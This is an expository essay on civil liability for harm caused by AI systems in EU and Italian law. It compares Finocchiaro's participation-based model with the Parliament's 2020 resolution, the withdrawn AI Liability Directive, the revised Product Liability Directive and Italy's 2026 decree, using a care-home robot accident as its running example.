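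Under Bertolini's rule, the care company bears the loss but cannot fit the sensors itself, though it could pay more for a safer robot or switch to another manufacturer. Under Marchisio's rule, the manufacturer would have little financial reason to fit them unless the standard required it. Bertolini doubts these incentives matter much. He finds no evidence that product liability has increased spending on safety, and thinks safety regulation and a firm's reputation do more. Marchisio believes liability has made ordinary products safer in many cases. If Bertolini is right, the choice between the rules should depend mostly on how cheaply and reliably victims are paid, which clearly favors having a single defendant.

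That advantage is compatible with Finocchiaro's model. The law could let the visitor claim the full €100,000 from the care company and set the firms' shares in advance. With the control percentages used above, the care company would collect €50,000 from the developer and €30,000 from the manufacturer without proving that either had made a mistake. The care company would bear the risk that one of them could not pay, unless a fund or insurance covered the loss.

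## How EU and Italian legislation compares with her model

Since Finocchiaro published her essay in 2020, EU and Italian lawmakers have produced four main texts on liability for AI, and none adopts her model. The European Parliament's proposal of October 2020 came closest but never became law. The rules that did become law mostly make it easier for victims to prove a defect or a breach of duty, whereas she wanted compensation without any search for an error. The comparisons below are inferences from her essay, not her own assessments of these texts.

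| Text | Who pays | What the victim must prove | Whether someone must find an error or defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finocchiaro's model (2020) | Everyone who takes part in the economic operation | Presumably only the harm and the system's part in it | No |
| Parliament's resolution (October 2020) | The operator of the system | The harm and the system's part in it | No for high-risk AI; for other AI, the operator must disprove fault |
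| AI Liability Directive (proposed 2022, withdrawn 2025) | Whoever is at fault under national law | Fault and harm, with help on causation | Yes, an error |
| Revised Product Liability Directive (2024) | The manufacturer, or certain other firms in the supply chain | Defect, harm and causation, with help on defect and causation | Yes, a defect, though a court may presume it |
| Italian decree on AI (2026) | Whoever is liable under existing law | Whatever existing law requires, with help on evidence and causation | It depends on the existing rule; the help on causation requires a breach of the AI Act |

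### Strict liability for operators

In its resolution of 20 October 2020, the European Parliament ruled out legal personhood for AI systems and attached a draft regulation that would make the "operator" of a system pay for the harm it causes. In the book by Palmirani and colleagues, Bomprezzi describes the operator as the party that is closest to the risk and benefits most from the system. Finocchiaro describes the party that should prevent the harm in much the same way.

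There could be more than one operator. A "frontend" operator decides how to use the system and benefits from it, as the care company does. A "backend" operator supplies data or continuing technical support, as the software developer might, unless the older product liability rules already covered it. The operators would be jointly liable to the victim and would divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. If the developer had 50% of the control and the care company 20%, as in the earlier example, they would pay about €71,000 and €29,000 of the visitor's €100,000. These rules would not apply to the manufacturer unless it also operated the robot.

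Finocchiaro's essay leaves open whether a firm that proves it took good precautions should escape liability. In the Parliament's draft, the answer depended on the type of system. The operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable unless force majeure caused the harm. A court would presume that the operator of any other system was at fault, but the operator could escape liability by proving that it had been careful. The care company followed the manual, so if its robot were not on the high-risk list, it could probably prove that it had been careful, and the visitor would receive nothing under the draft.

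The draft's rules for high-risk systems are therefore close to Finocchiaro's model, while its other rules are closer to existing Italian law on dangerous activities. The draft also differs from her 2020 model in listing high-risk systems, since her model has no risk classes. Her objection to the fixed classes in the draft AI Act would apply to this list too.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Parliament cannot formally propose EU legislation, and the Commission chose a different approach. On 28 September 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, together with a revision of the product liability rules. The directive would have kept each country's fault-based liability rules, so victims could still have recovered damages under them only if the defendant was at fault. It would have helped victims prove their claims through access to evidence and a presumption of causation.

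Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing harm. The claimant would first have had to present a plausible claim and try to obtain the evidence from the company. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence concerned.

The presumption of causation concerns the link between the defendant's carelessness and the AI system's behaviour. With an opaque system, this link is harder to prove than the one between the system's behaviour and the injury. A court could have presumed it if the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, and the system's behaviour had caused the injury. The defendant could then have tried to disprove the link.

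Suppose the developer's files showed that it had skipped a required test in narrow corridors. The visitor could prove carelessness from the files and the collision from the camera. She could not prove that the missing test explained the turn, but she could rely on the presumption for that link. If the files showed that the developer had done every test properly, there would be no carelessness to prove, and she would lose. This second situation led Finocchiaro to propose a new model.

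### Why the Commission withdrew it

According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, lawmakers suspended discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. That September, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended replacing the AI-focused directive with a regulation on liability for software in general. In December 2024, members of the legal affairs committee disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise this area.

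In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no "foreseeable agreement". The formal withdrawal appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025.

There were reasons to abandon the proposed directive. In May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Bomprezzi considers it technically complex and not very efficient. She thinks it relied too heavily on presumptions and would have been difficult to coordinate with member states' liability systems. The revised Product Liability Directive had also become law by then, which would give many people physically injured by AI another way to seek compensation.

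The main counterargument is that product liability covers only some kinds of harm. Suppose a recruitment program rejects a qualified applicant because of her sex. She has no physical injury, damaged property or lost data, so she cannot use the revised product liability rules. She has to sue under another law, and she may be unable to show how the program reached its result. The AI Liability Directive could have helped her obtain that evidence. It could also have helped people sue careless users of AI, such as a care home that ignored warnings.

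Bomprezzi also warns that separate national laws could fragment the EU market, whichever liability model lawmakers prefer. She sees the withdrawal as part of a longer shift. In 2017 the Parliament treated civil liability as central to governing AI, but from 2021 the Commission focused on the AI Act's preventive duties and made liability secondary.

For someone who shares Finocchiaro's aims, the loss was probably modest in cases like the care home accident, where nobody may have been careless, but it was larger in the rejected applicant's case.

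### What the revised Product Liability Directive changes

The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive on 23 October 2024, and liability under it still depends on the product being defective. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the directive largely follows the previous regime and differs mainly in its rules on digital products and those that help victims prove their claims.

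The Italian government's draft for putting the directive into national law reached the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, on 7 August 2026. The draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026), is the source for the details below and follows the directive closely on the points that matter here.

Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The visitor could therefore sue the developer of the learning program as well as the robot's manufacturer, if the program made the robot defective and the manufacturer had integrated it or agreed to its integration. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative, and in some cases the firm that stored and shipped the product. If no such firm can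 be identified in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names its supplier within a month of her request.

Using the robot does not by itself put the care company on the list. The company would join the list if it substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service. Finocchiaro's model would make the company contribute either way.

**Defects that appear after sale.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a consumer can legitimately expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects it. The manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned the dangerous behaviour after delivery if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update while the manufacturer still controls the product. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so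 a manufacturer that can update the robot remotely would find it hard to use this argument.

If a claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the defendant to present this evidence in a form that people can understand, which matters when it consists of thousands of lines of sensor data. The court must also protect trade secrets.

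A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The visitor shows that the robot did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused her injury during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The last of these presumptions could decide the case. The recording shows a meal-carrying robot swinging round and knocking over a person in a corridor, which looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court accepts the presumption, the manufacturer has to show that the robot was not defective, even though the manufacturer cannot explain why it turned.

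The manufacturer might reply that the robot turned to avoid an obstacle, as its designers intended. The visitor could then rely on a further presumption if she showed that technical complexity made the defect excessively difficult to prove and that the robot was probably defective. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes causation if the injury is of a kind consistent with the defect.

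Under the most important remaining defence for self-learning systems, a manufacturer is not liable if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. This defence may not cover all of Finocchiaro's unpredictable systems. It should fail, for example, if engineers already knew that robots of this type sometimes misjudge corridors. If nobody could have discovered the defect, the visitor bears the loss under this regime, but she would still receive compensation under Finocchiaro's model.

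A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. The maker of a component has a defence if the defect came from the design of the whole product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Each of these defences again requires someone to investigate the source of the problem.

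Compensation covers death, physical or psychological injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover the defective product itself, property used exclusively for professional purposes, or professional data. The visitor's €100,000 is covered because all of it results from her injury. If the robot also damaged the care company's kitchen, the company would have to rely on other law.

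**How firms divide the cost.** Firms liable for the same harm are jointly liable to the victim. A firm that pays can recover from the others according to the size of the risk attributable to each, the seriousness of any fault and its consequences. In case of doubt they pay equal shares, so the manufacturer and the developer would each bear €50,000. This regime is closer to Finocchiaro's model than Article 2055 of the Civil Code is, because it considers the size of the risk as well as fault. But a manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek recovery from a small software firm, and it would then bear the whole €100,000.

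The draft would apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. If the care company bought its robot in 2025, the old rules would still govern the visitor's claim, even if the accident happened in 2028.

The revised regime may produce nearly the result Finocchiaro wanted for the visitor, because a court can award compensation without learning why the robot turned. But the court does this by presuming a defect, which the defendant can always try to disprove. Expensive expert evidence therefore remains part of the system, even if the manufacturer has more reason to pay for it.

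### The Italian decree on AI

Italy passed an AI law, Law 132/2025, on 23 September 2025. Article 24 gave the government twelve months to issue decrees on several subjects, including civil liability. Parliament told the government to protect injured people, partly through specific rules on the burden of proof that took account of the AI Act's risk classes and duties. Parliament wanted to change how victims prove their claims, but it did not call for a new model of who should pay.

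The government used its delegated power in time. Legislative Decree 160/2026, which contains the liability rules, took effect on 30 September 2026, as the legal news service NT+ Diritto reported in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Legislative Decree 179/2026, which adapts Italian law to the AI Act more generally, has been in force since 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026).

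The liability rules take up only five articles of Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft that the government sent to Parliament in June. The published decree may differ in detail, but NT+ Diritto confirms that it presumes that a breach caused the damage.

Under the draft, anyone who plausibly claims that the use of an AI system harmed them can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, including the system's logs, its risk management file, relevant technical documentation and information on human oversight. The AI Act requires all of these for high-risk systems. If the defendant withholds them without good reason, the court, after weighing the other evidence, treats the claimant's allegations as admitted. A third party who refuses disclosure faces a fine of €1,500 to €10,000.

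This gives accountability a role that Finocchiaro did not describe in 2020. The victim can use the records of a firm's precautions as evidence, and a firm that cannot produce them may lose the case.

Read literally, the presumption of causation is circular. The court presumes a causal link between a breach of the AI Act and harm that "derives" from it, but a claimant who has shown that the harm derives from the breach has already proved the link. Courts will presumably require claimants to prove only a breach and a harm that could plausibly follow from it.

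Even on that reading, the presumption helps the visitor only if someone broke the rules. If the manufacturer had failed to test the robot properly, she could rely on the presumption. If it had only failed to keep logs, it could probably disprove the causal link, because missing logs would not have caused the robot to knock her over. If every firm had complied with the AI Act, the presumption would not apply and she would need another basis for her claim, although compliance alone does not release a defendant from liability.

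An injured person already has a claim under Article 2051 of the Civil Code, on things in custody, which does not require them to find an error. The Italian draft refers to Articles 2050 and 2051 in its preamble but does not change either. Italy therefore relied on existing rules, an approach Finocchiaro generally favours but considers insufficient for liability.

The draft also lets a victim claim directly from the defendant's insurer, up to the policy limit. She can first ask the company she holds responsible whether it has insurance, and it has thirty days to answer. This protects her if the care company has a policy but no money. However, the draft does not make insurance compulsory, as Sara Calì and Maurizio Hazan point out in NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026), so she has no insurer to claim from if the company never bought a policy. The fund or insurance that Finocchiaro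 suggests to back the liability rules would protect victims reliably only if participation were mandatory.

These Italian rules largely resemble the AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew, and in some respects they go further. Access to evidence is not limited to high-risk systems, although most of the listed documents exist only for those. It also extends to claims for breach of contract. Italy has in effect kept the help with proof that the EU abandoned. A visitor to a care home in another member state may have no such help, which is the kind of fragmentation Bomprezzi warned about.

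### Whether Italy could adopt her model alone

EU law limits how far Italy could go on its own. According to the recitals of Unione europea's *Direttiva UE 2024 2853* (2024), member states should not keep or introduce rules that are stricter or more lenient than the directive within its scope. They can still allow claims on grounds other than a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, such as breach of contract.

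Italy could probably make the care company strictly liable for any injury its robot causes, since Article 2051 already comes close to this. Making the manufacturer pay a fixed share when nobody has shown a defect would be riskier. The manufacturer could argue that this was a stricter form of product liability. Supporters of Finocchiaro's model could reply that the manufacturer pays because it took part in the economic operation, whether or not its product was defective. It is unclear which argument would win.

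A compensation fund might cause fewer problems, because firms would contribute to it without being liable for a particular accident. The full model, which makes the manufacturer and the developer directly liable, would be safer as EU legislation. Finocchiaro herself thought rules on AI should be made at EU level.
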